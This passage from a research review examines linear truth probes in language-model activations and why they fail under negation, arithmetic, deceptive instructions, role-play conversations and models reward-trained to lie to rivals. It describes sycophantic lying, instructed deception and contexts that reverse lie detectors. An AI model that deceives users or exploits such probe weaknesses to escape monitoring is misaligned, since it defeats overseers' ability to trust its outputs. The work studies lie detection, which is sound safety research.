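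For simple facts, the choice of layer largely explains the dispute over negation. It does not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three late layers of their model (52, 56 and 60) and still got reversed results. Their model was older, and they read activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Bao and colleagues' comparison of Llama models suggests that the model's age and ability matter, since probes on the weakest one did not transfer to negations on any of six topics.

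### Where counting and arithmetic weaken the signal

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model must do to judge a statement. Some statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others were equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Truth became linearly readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later, and often incompletely, for counting and arithmetic.

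With lists of two cities, probes reached an AUROC of about 1.0, possibly because the task only requires checking two separate facts. The AUROC fell to about 0.8 with three cities and dropped little further with longer lists. The direction also changed with list length. A probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

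Other results suggest a shared direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities, which have little in common with the sums except that they can be true or false.

The results on harder tasks may reflect a weaker truth signal more than several truth directions. At the same layer, the probe's direction accounted for 17 percent of the variation in activations for plain city statements, 1.1 percent for counting in lists of five and 0.5 percent for sums with three operations. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions. If a model hasn't worked out the sum by the final token, its activations don't encode whether the statement is true, so no probe, linear or otherwise, could detect it. Harder statements were also longer, which could have affected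 the probes.

### Five directions that change the answer

All of these experiments read activations without altering them. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) instead searched for several directions that each control the model's answer. They asked models to reply "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, then used optimization to find vectors at right angles to one another. Adding a vector to the activations should produce "Yes" for false statements, deleting it should produce "No" for true ones, and neither should disturb the model's replies to unrelated instructions. All weighted sums of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone, the many-dimensional counterpart of a wedge.

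To test each cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from inside it. They report the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after the intervention:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
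| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models appear to have at least five independent directions that control their answers, but this does not imply five truth signals. Suppose a model's answers depend on a single truth signal along the vector u = (v₁ + … + v₅)/√5, where v₁ to v₅ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Each has a cosine of 0.45 with u, so adding enough of any one pushes the activation along u and changes "No" to "Yes". Deletion is a stricter test, because removing one of the five takes away only a fifth of the signal along u. But deletion also removes whatever the average activation contains along that vector, so it can act as a constant push towards "No".

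A simpler possibility is that the direction represents agreement with the user. Such a direction would meet the same requirements, because "Yes" always means "true" in these prompts. Yu and colleagues obtained similar results with the replies "true" and "false", which rules out an effect tied to the word "Yes", but the effect could still be tied to agreement.

They argue that the difference-of-means direction captures only one aspect of truth, since in Gemma-2-9B it has a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first vector of each cone and about 0.000000001 with the rest. The near-zero values are suspiciously small, because two random directions in that model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of around 0.017. The near-perfect right angles therefore probably come from the search procedure and aren't evidence about the model.

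### Different tasks, different directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for many directions. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-7B answer questions from seven collections, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, and used another language model to grade the answers. For each collection, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the answer to predict whether the model's answer was correct. A probe trained this way may detect the model's confidence instead of the truth of a statement.

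Probes transferred well between three collections of factual questions, but performance dropped substantially between most other pairs. The cosine between probes was below 0.5 for most pairs and above 0.7 for the two most similar collections. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so calling these probes "orthogonal" overstates how different their directions are. The cosines explained only 35 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred.

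Azizian and colleagues then forced each probe to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation as possible. For most pairs of probes, the numbers used overlapped by less than 15 percent. This is weaker evidence for separate directions than it seems, because the choice among numbers that carry the same information is almost arbitrary under this constraint. A better test compared the probe trained on each collection with the best weighted sum of the other six probes for that collection. The sum did worse, so at least part of each direction is specific to its task.

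Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. They used the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers to fifty questions as a direction, then chose the answer to each new question whose activation lay furthest along it. In three of five models, the directions for ARC (school science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had cosines below 0.16 with one another. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partial exceptions, with cosines of up to 0.30 and 0.31.

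The table shows the change in accuracy for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Questions | Direction from ARC | Direction from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +41.5 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | −11.0 | about +6 |

The TruthfulQA row supports separate directions, but the biology row does not. The ARC direction worked well on the biology questions even though it is nearly at right angles to the biology direction, which was itself useless on them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small, noisy set of biology examples. If the biology direction is mostly noise, its low cosine with the ARC direction is not evidence of a separate kind of correctness.

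Noise probably lowers the other cosines as well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the length of the average difference for ARC is 8.1 times the typical spread in a single dimension. The random error in an average of fifty examples, added up over 2,048 dimensions, is about √(2048/50) ≈ 6.4 times that spread. Two directions computed from separate sets of fifty ARC questions would have a cosine of only about (8.1² − 6.4²)/8.1² ≈ 0.38, although both measure the same thing. Angles between estimated directions are therefore poor evidence unless the researcher also reports how closely separate estimates of the same direction agree.

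The direction is a weak detector of truth. On single ARC answers, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among a model's free-form answers, accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile these findings. According to the hypothesis, a model has directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for all kinds of truth to some that work for only one. The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

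- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

Linear probes trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the other four, though part of this success may come from how the data were made. For every kind except the ethical one, a language model wrote true claims and then made them false, sometimes by inserting "not". The word is therefore associated with falsehood in those four sets, and a probe that learned this association from one set could use it on the others.

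The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model first answers a science or mathematics question. It is then given the question again with a short biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the reply counts as a lie. The comparison cases use the same biography and question, but the user prefers the model's original answer. Only 8.5 percent of the 70B model's replies were sycophantic.

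In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user expects falsehoods and true statements count as lies. This definition is peculiar because a true statement does not contradict what the model represents as true and is therefore not a lie in the sense used here. On these labels, a perfect detector of truth would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The probes scored near 0.55, so they tracked neither. The instruction to be dishonest had apparently changed the activations enough to disrupt the truth signal that the probes had learned.

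A single linear probe trained on every kind of truth and lie did well on each kind, about as well as the best probe for that kind. A flat boundary can therefore separate honest from dishonest statements even when the prompt reverses which statements count as dishonest. As with the word "not", the activations must contain a dimension that already combines truth with its context.

### Removing directions one at a time

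Ying and colleagues proposed that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. To test this, they trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, a test in which a simulated trading agent lies about using inside information. The other four also worked across all domains.

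They then deleted the general directions, and others shared by several domains, and trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions classified their own domain well and the others at close to chance. In another experiment, they erased one kind of truth at a time using LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a chosen label. Probes trained on the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to only some of the other domains, and which ones depended on what had been erased. In a statistical model of these results, most of the signal came from directions shared by three to six domains.

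The domain-specific directions are stronger evidence for several truth signals than the five general ones. Five probes at right angles can all detect the same shift in activations, as in the example of a single vector u, because removing one probe's direction from the activations does not remove the whole difference between true and false statements. A shared shift is a weaker explanation for a direction that works in only one domain. Such a direction could still reflect an accidental feature of one dataset, and the machine-written statements may well contain such features.

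Steering gives some support to the specific directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type, on 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5 percent on average (0.05 in log ratio), while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent (−0.07). These changes in confidence are small and rarely change the answer. The test also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from factual data like the test questions, while the general direction also included sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio more than the general one did.

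### Does a shared direction cover a lie nobody trained on?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that the truth directions of different tasks are irreconcilable, while Ying and colleagues report directions that work across all the domains they tested. The decisive difference between the experiments is the training data. In their main test, Azizian and colleagues train a probe on six collections and test it on an unseen seventh. Ying and colleagues train their successful probe on examples from every domain in the test.

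Both results can hold in the same model. Suppose that true examples shift activations by +u₁ and false ones by −u₁ in one task, by +u₂ and −u₂ in another, and so on for K training tasks. If these unit vectors are all at right angles, the tasks share no truth direction. Yet the single probe w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K scores every true example +1 and every false example −1 in all K tasks. In a new task, where truth shifts activations along another direction at right angles to the rest, the same probe scores every example 0, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

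Azizian and colleagues' own results resemble this example. A single probe trained on all seven collections did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes, so the two studies agree on this point. It also did about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven. Ying and colleagues consider whether their general directions might also be sums of specific ones, which would explain why those directions detect dishonesty but do not make the model more truthful.

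The example is too extreme for the five kinds of truth, because probes transfer between them, so some of the signal must be shared. But it is close to what happened with sycophantic lies. The joint probe shows that one direction covers both sycophancy and ordinary falsehoods, but not that anyone would have found it without examples of sycophancy.

Training on more domains might close the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training probes on more than 40 datasets, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. As *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* summarizes the results, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on others, while probes trained on the large mixture transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six collections was not enough to close the gap. More varied questions may also do little to help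 probes detect lies told for new motives. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog cites the finding in *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) that detectors fail to generalize across types of lie.

A detector's threshold may also stop working on a new task. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30 percent of wrong answers in a task it had not seen. With the usual threshold, it accepted 34 percent on average and 69 percent or more in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious threshold lowered the average to 9 percent, but the probe then accepted only 24 percent of correct answers.

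### Several directions are not yet curvature

Every structure in these studies is flat. Bürger and colleagues' plane is a two-dimensional linear subspace, the cones lie inside linear subspaces of up to five dimensions, and the general and specific directions are ordinary vectors. Yu and colleagues say that having several directions that influence truthfulness does not prove the representation is non-linear. Low cosines between directions don't prove it either, and they depend on the choice of metric. In the spectrum study, a cosine that accounts for the spread of activations predicted transfer far better than the ordinary cosine.

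Several truth directions would require a curved or bent boundary only if they conflicted. Suppose truth shifted activations by +u in one context and by −u in another, and no other dimension distinguished true from false. A single weighted sum would then fail, as it does for the corners of the square. The joint probes show that the domains tested so far do not conflict in this way.

Nonlinear probes, which can learn curved boundaries, have not solved the problem of transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann's four-layer networks failed on negations. Azizian and colleagues trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with another component choosing among them for each input, and it did no better on unseen datasets than a linear probe with the same training data. But a nonlinear probe, like a linear one, can fail to transfer because its training examples do not cover the new case. These tests therefore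 don't show whether a curved boundary separates true from false statements better when both kinds of probe train on suitable examples. Neither Poulis and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues tested this, since both looked only for linear structure.

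## Why do truth probes change or fail when the context changes?

### Premises placed before a statement

A statement given to a language model usually follows other text, such as a question, an instruction or a whole conversation, and the model's activations on the statement depend on that text. A truth probe's output should change with the earlier text only when that text bears on whether the statement is true. For example, "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until something establishes which children it refers to, so the probe's output should depend on the description that precedes it.

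*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested both requirements by placing premises before a statement. In one dataset, the statement proposes an answer to a school science question, such as "June" for the month when New York has its shortest days. The premises supply relevant facts, such as that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. One logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on questions without premises, gave the proposed answers an average probability of 0.50 when there were no premises. With premises, right answers averaged 0.78 and wrong ones 0.24. A direction learned without context can therefore still respond correctly to context.

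The same probe also responded to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated premises, then divided the resulting change in the probe's output by the change the real premises caused. A ratio of 0 would be ideal, and a ratio of 1 means that irrelevant text changed the output as much as relevant text did. The ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. For a probe trained on questions with premises, the ratios were lower, at 0.43 and 0.56 respectively. These ratios ignore the direction of the change, so they don't measure how often irrelevant text made the probe wrong.

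The researchers then pushed Llama-2-13B's activations for affirmed premises towards "false". The probe rated the right answers that followed up to about ten percentage points less probable, and the wrong answers more probable. If the push had simply carried over into the later activations, both kinds of answer should have become less probable. The result suggests that the model uses something along this direction when inferring what follows from a premise.

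### How far does the truth vector turn?

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change in direction itself. They gave four models a statement and told them to write either in support of it or against it, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt. One of the two texts is true and the other false. For each statement and layer, they took the activation just before the true text and subtracted the activation just before the false one. Call this truth vector v₀ without the passage and v₁ with it. The angle θ between the two and the relative magnitude m are given by

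cos θ = v₀·v₁ / (|v₀| |v₁|)

m = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

After such a turn, a fixed probe with direction v₀ separates the average scores of true and false statements by |v₁| cos θ. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve and the class averages start four standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the vector turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, the gap between the averages halves, but the AUROC falls only to 0.92. At 90 degrees the AUROC is 0.5, and beyond that the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

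Adarsh and colleagues found that the angle between the two vectors changed in three phases. In early layers, the vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle then shrank, and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models, though it never reached zero. In the last phase, it stayed level for most kinds of passage, but in three of the models it grew again for political fact checks and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

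The contradictory passages turned the vector more than those that agreed with the model. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random or unrelated text did. Passages that agreed with the model turned it between 10 degrees less and 2.5 degrees more than such text. The relative magnitude in this model was between 1.01 and 1.34 across eight datasets, so context tended to push true and false further apart. The growth was modest, because the relative magnitude compares squared lengths and a value of 1.34 means a vector about 16 percent longer. In the other three models, the values ranged from 0.85 to 1.26, so context pushed true and false apart in some cases and closer together in others.

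These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they appear. Each vector is the activation for supporting a statement minus the activation for opposing it, with the sign reversed if the statement is false. Reversing both vectors leaves θ and m unchanged, so both numbers would be the same even if every truth label in the data were wrong. They measure how context changes the contrast between supporting and opposing a claim. The convergence in the middle layers could reflect a general representation of supporting a claim that has little to do with truth.

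The average also uses the angles of single statements. Each angle includes effects specific to one statement and its passage, which tend to make it larger. A probe trained on many statements averages out most of these effects, so the direction it learns may rotate less than θ suggests.

### Instructions to judge and instructions to deceive

Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?", a question that adds no information about them. For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts joined by "and", the two probes were almost perpendicular. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned probes, which suggests that the important difference is between reading a statement and judging it. The two prompts end in different punctuation, but a control with matching punctuation gave consistent results at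 the layers where probes can detect truth.

Probes sometimes transferred even when their weights were perpendicular. For plain and negated statements about cities, the probe trained on bare statements lost much of its AUROC only at particular layers. Adding a question that called for a judgment also made some probes more general. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained only the text, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question was added. The question may lead the model to compute a verdict that it represents similarly for equations and for facts about cities.

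A model can also be instructed to give the wrong verdict. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements honestly, neutrally or incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 percent under the honest instruction to 10 percent under the deceptive one. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less often. Accuracy fell from 99 to 60 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 96 to 92 percent for Mistral-7B.

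Long and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the three instructions, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B the probes could predict the instructed reply, "True" or "False", under all three. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed reply is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the reply also predicts the truth once its sign is reversed. Truth is therefore still linearly readable when the model is told to lie, but because the probes were trained separately, the result doesn't show that it is readable along the same direction. Long and colleagues conclude that one flat boundary works throughout and that the model keeps its factual knowledge while changing its choice of word late in the computation, which is more than the experiment supports.

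They also compared the models' average activations using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deceptive instruction changed these features most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral instructions gave similar features. But the average can change without the truth direction changing. If an instruction adds the same vector to every activation, a linear probe's scores all move by the same amount, so its AUROC stays the same, although its threshold may now be wrong. Some of the features may also respond to words that differ between the prompts, such as "dishonest" and "deceptive".

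### Conversations that reverse a probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied contexts that build up over several exchanges. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to tell right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about basic science. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrongly answered examples. On new questions, the probe now scored wrong answers above right ones.

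The probe might have learned to detect the answer that suits the situation, which is nearly always the true one in ordinary use. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples with truthful labels to the training data. The new probe worked on opposite day but failed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly but reversed its ranking for questions about chakras. The same happened with questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that subject, although the "true" answers to those questions are open to dispute.

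The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's ranking shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written at the user's request changed the ranking much less. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, in which the activations reflect what is true for the character speaking. A lie detector built on such a probe could miss a falsehood that fits the character.

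Training can cause a similar but lasting change. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares models before and after post-training on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. The table shows how well probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detect these lies, measured by AUROC.

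| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Post-training apparently moves sycophantic lies away from ordinary falsehoods in activation space. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests this might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and something else could cause both the sycophancy and the change in activations. Even before post-training, a score of 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector.

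### One probe with two possible meanings

All these results invite the conclusion that context moved or removed the truth signal. Jayabahu shows why a failed probe does not establish this, using the game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, the answer that the rules of the game require:

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
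|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials has the same weights whichever column supplies the labels. Testing it on more ally trials can't show which column it predicts, because the labels agree there too.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the two interpretations make opposite predictions. The AUROC for the true bit is the probability that the probe scores a random trial whose true bit is 1 higher than one whose true bit is 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is the probability of the reverse, so the two add up to 1 if ties count as half. A probe that looks broken because its AUROC for truth is 0.006 therefore detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

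Jayabahu trained a second probe on both kinds of trial to separate the labels. The prompt also assigned random letters to the two answers on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | How it learned to answer rivals | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
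|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, but it gives every rival the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, but it gives every rival the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The true bit was linearly readable in every case, including those where the ally-trained probe was almost perfectly reversed.

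The last two rows help explain which signal the reversed probes picked up. Both models answered allies correctly but gave rivals one fixed bit, whatever the truth. An ally-trained probe may combine a truth signal with a signal for the model's own answer. If so, the answer signal is constant on these models' rival trials and can't affect the ranking, so the truth signal produces a high AUROC. In the models that deceive reliably, the answer varies and opposes the truth, so a strong enough answer signal reverses the ranking. This explanation fits the table, but Jayabahu did not directly test whether the probes detect the actual or the prescribed answer.

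The reversal resembles the failure of probes on negated statements, with the listener's role in place of the word "not". The answer signal corresponds to the flipping direction, and the probe ranks rival trials backwards when that signal is stronger than the truth signal. The parallel is only approximate, because Jayabahu used logistic regression instead of a difference of means, but it suggests that the reversal may appear late in the model because the answer signal grows as the model prepares its reply. In one run on Gemma-2-9B, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials perfectly in earlier layers, then its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42.

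### An exclusive-or that a linear probe can read

The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, so recovering it from those two features alone would require a curved boundary, as with the corners of the square. The linear probe trained on both roles must therefore use another signal. In the final layers of four reward-trained models, the cosine between this probe and the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would be −1 if the signal were the ally-trained direction with its sign reversed.

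The comparison between the two probes has two weaknesses. First, the probe trained on both roles had 700 examples, while the ally-trained probe had about 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. The extra data probably doesn't explain much, because the two labels are identical in ally trials and adding more of them wouldn't change that. The more serious weakness is that the probe may only read a stored copy of the bit in the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the bit was already perfectly readable at layer 4, as we would expect of a copy.

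Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model must infer the bit. For example, queue P might hold 74 items and queue Q 21, with the bit defined as 1 if P holds fewer than Q and 0 otherwise. The bit is then the exclusive-or of two features, which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more". At layers 8 and 16 of Gemma-2-9B, linear probes identified each of these features with an AUROC of 1.000, but the AUROC for the bit was only 0.442 and 0.530. By layer 24 it had risen to 1.000. From layer 28, a probe trained on two kinds of prompt also worked on two others with different subjects and wording, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98.

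This is good evidence that the late signal is more than a copied digit, and that later layers combine two separate features into one that a linear probe can read. But the model was poor at deceiving. In one run, it lied on only 54.5 percent of rival trials and answered 73.3 percent of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has yet shown both the ally-trained probe's near-zero score and the recovered signal in a model that had to work out the truth.

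### Did the direction move, or only the probe?

Several of the studies above train a separate probe in each context and compare the results, which can exaggerate how much the model's activations changed. Jayabahu tested the same unmodified Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals. For 14 of the wordings, each wording had its own probe, trained on ally trials. These probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings had reversed the representation of truth. But a single probe, trained on the remaining wording and not retrained, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same 14.

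For one wording, the separately fitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified new ally trials perfectly. Since the activations were identical, the difference came entirely from the weights. The activations did vary with the wording in deeper layers, but one fixed direction still worked. The near-perpendicular probes that Poulis and colleagues found could partly reflect the fact that different weights can classify the same trials equally well, which may be why perpendicular weights often transferred.

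A probe applied unchanged to a new task can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both roles with a stated bit to the task with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained linear probes reached 1.000. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the truth direction differs between the two tasks, because the original probes may have learned to detect the digit in the prompt instead of the true bit. Those two labels are identical whenever the prompt states the bit, so training on both roles could not separate them, although it did remove another ambiguity.

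### Four explanations for a failed probe

When a probe that worked in one context fails in another, at least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The truth direction moved | The old probe fails even though its training data separated truth from competing labels, while a new linear probe trained in the new context works |
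| The training label was ambiguous | The old probe's scores follow another label that agreed with truth in training, and adding examples where the two disagree repairs it |
| The truth signal is missing | No classifier, linear or flexible, recovers the truth in the new context, and the model can't give the right answer when asked honestly |
| The boundary is curved | A linear probe fails even when trained on suitable examples from the new context, while a flexible classifier trained on the same examples works on held-out ones |

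All four tests need examples from the new context with known truth values. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have none, and can then infer very little about the cause from an AUROC of 0.5 or below. Even with labels, it is hard to prove that the signal is missing, because the information might be at another layer or token. It is also hard to prove that the direction has moved, because researchers can rule out only the competing labels they think of.

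The probe that failed on opposite day fits the second explanation, because adding training examples that separated truth from the expected answer fixed it. Sycophantic lies look more like the first. Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods score slightly above chance on them rather than giving reversed answers. Training on both domains together produces a linear probe that works on both, so the signal is present and separating it doesn't require a curved boundary.

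The probe's behavior in the chakra conversation is still not fully explained. The truth direction cannot have changed for every topic, since the same probe still ranked general science questions correctly at the same point in the conversation. The probe's outputs closely matched the model's answers, which suggests that it had learned "true for the current speaker" rather than "true". Opposite-day examples alone could not distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a new probe on questions about the conversation's subject, so they can't say whether a separate linear signal for the actual truth survived.

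The inferred bit at layers 8 and 16 is the best candidate for a curved boundary. Both inputs that determine it were perfectly readable there, so a nonlinear classifier could have combined them to recover the bit, even though the linear probe was at chance. Jayabahu did not train one, and its success would have been hard to interpret, because the classifier could have compared the queues and applied the rule itself, before the model had computed the answer.

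## Do curved decision boundaries detect lies better than flat ones?

Several groups have compared linear and nonlinear classifiers trained on the same activations.

### When a flat boundary is the best one

Suppose the activations of true statements follow a many-dimensional bell curve with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of false statements follow one with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. No score then ranks statements better than the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities, which is

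score = ½hᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)h + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)·h + constant

The first term multiplies entries of h with one another, which curves the boundary. If both classes have the same covariance Σ, this term vanishes and the score is linear, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). A curved boundary is therefore needed only when the classes differ in spread, not just in their means.

For example, if a one-dimensional activation h has mean 0 for both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for true statements and 2 for false ones, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. The score −h², which is higher for activations closer to zero, has an AUROC of 0.70. If both standard deviations are instead 1 and the means are 2 apart, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.92, and no nonlinear score can do better.

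### Correct and incorrect answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for this difference in 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion weights. They fed the models both correct and incorrect answers to each TruthfulQA question and took the activation at the last token. Linear probes separated the two kinds of answer with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97.

They then tested how many dimensions a probe needs, using partial least squares, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which activations vary most closely with the label. In every model, a probe restricted to these directions did best with two to eight of them. With 32, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.62 in GPT-2, though only from 0.951 to 0.939 in Qwen2.5-14B. Two to eight is the best range for a probe with limited training data, because each added dimension also adds a weight that can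 fit noise. On Qwen2-7B, the best number ranged from 2 to 12 across four datasets. A single dimension always came within 0.09 of the best AUROC.

In five of the models, Cho and colleagues also measured how many dimensions affect the model's prediction. They searched for a subspace in which swapping the components of a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction. The best-scoring subspaces had one to five dimensions, though their advantage was sometimes small. In Llama-3.2-3B, three dimensions scored 0.944 and 32 scored 0.935.

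The comparison covered nine models and tested the boundaries in an eight-dimensional subspace chosen by partial least squares. The table shows the difference between each classifier's AUROC and the linear probe's.

| Classifier | How it decides | Lowest and highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means | By the nearer mean | −0.003 to +0.020 |
| Mahalanobis distance | By the nearer mean after whitening | −0.004 to +0.014 |
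| Nearest neighbours | By the labels of the closest training examples | −0.029 to +0.002 |
| Kernel support vector machine | By a boundary that can curve | −0.024 to −0.004 |
| Nearest convex hull | By the nearer of two regions, each enclosing one class | −0.051 to −0.022 |

Cho and colleagues describe all of these classifiers as within 0.02 of the linear probe. Their own figures support this for the first two, while the three more flexible ones were mostly worse, some by more than 0.02. The first rule is simply the difference-of-means probe in another form. For a mean μ₁ of correct answers and a mean μ₀ of incorrect ones,

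|h − μ₀|² − |h − μ₁|² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h + constant

so the points at equal distance from both means form a hyperplane. That such a simple rule does as well as anything else suggests that the classes differ mainly in their means.

Two further tests on Qwen2-7B support the same conclusion. A classifier that estimates a separate covariance for each class, and so can use differences in spread, reached an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.910 for logistic regression. This gain is small compared with the standard deviation across test folds, which was about 0.04. Representing each class by two or three centres instead of one lowered the AUROC to 0.886 and 0.897 respectively, as expected if each class forms a single cloud.

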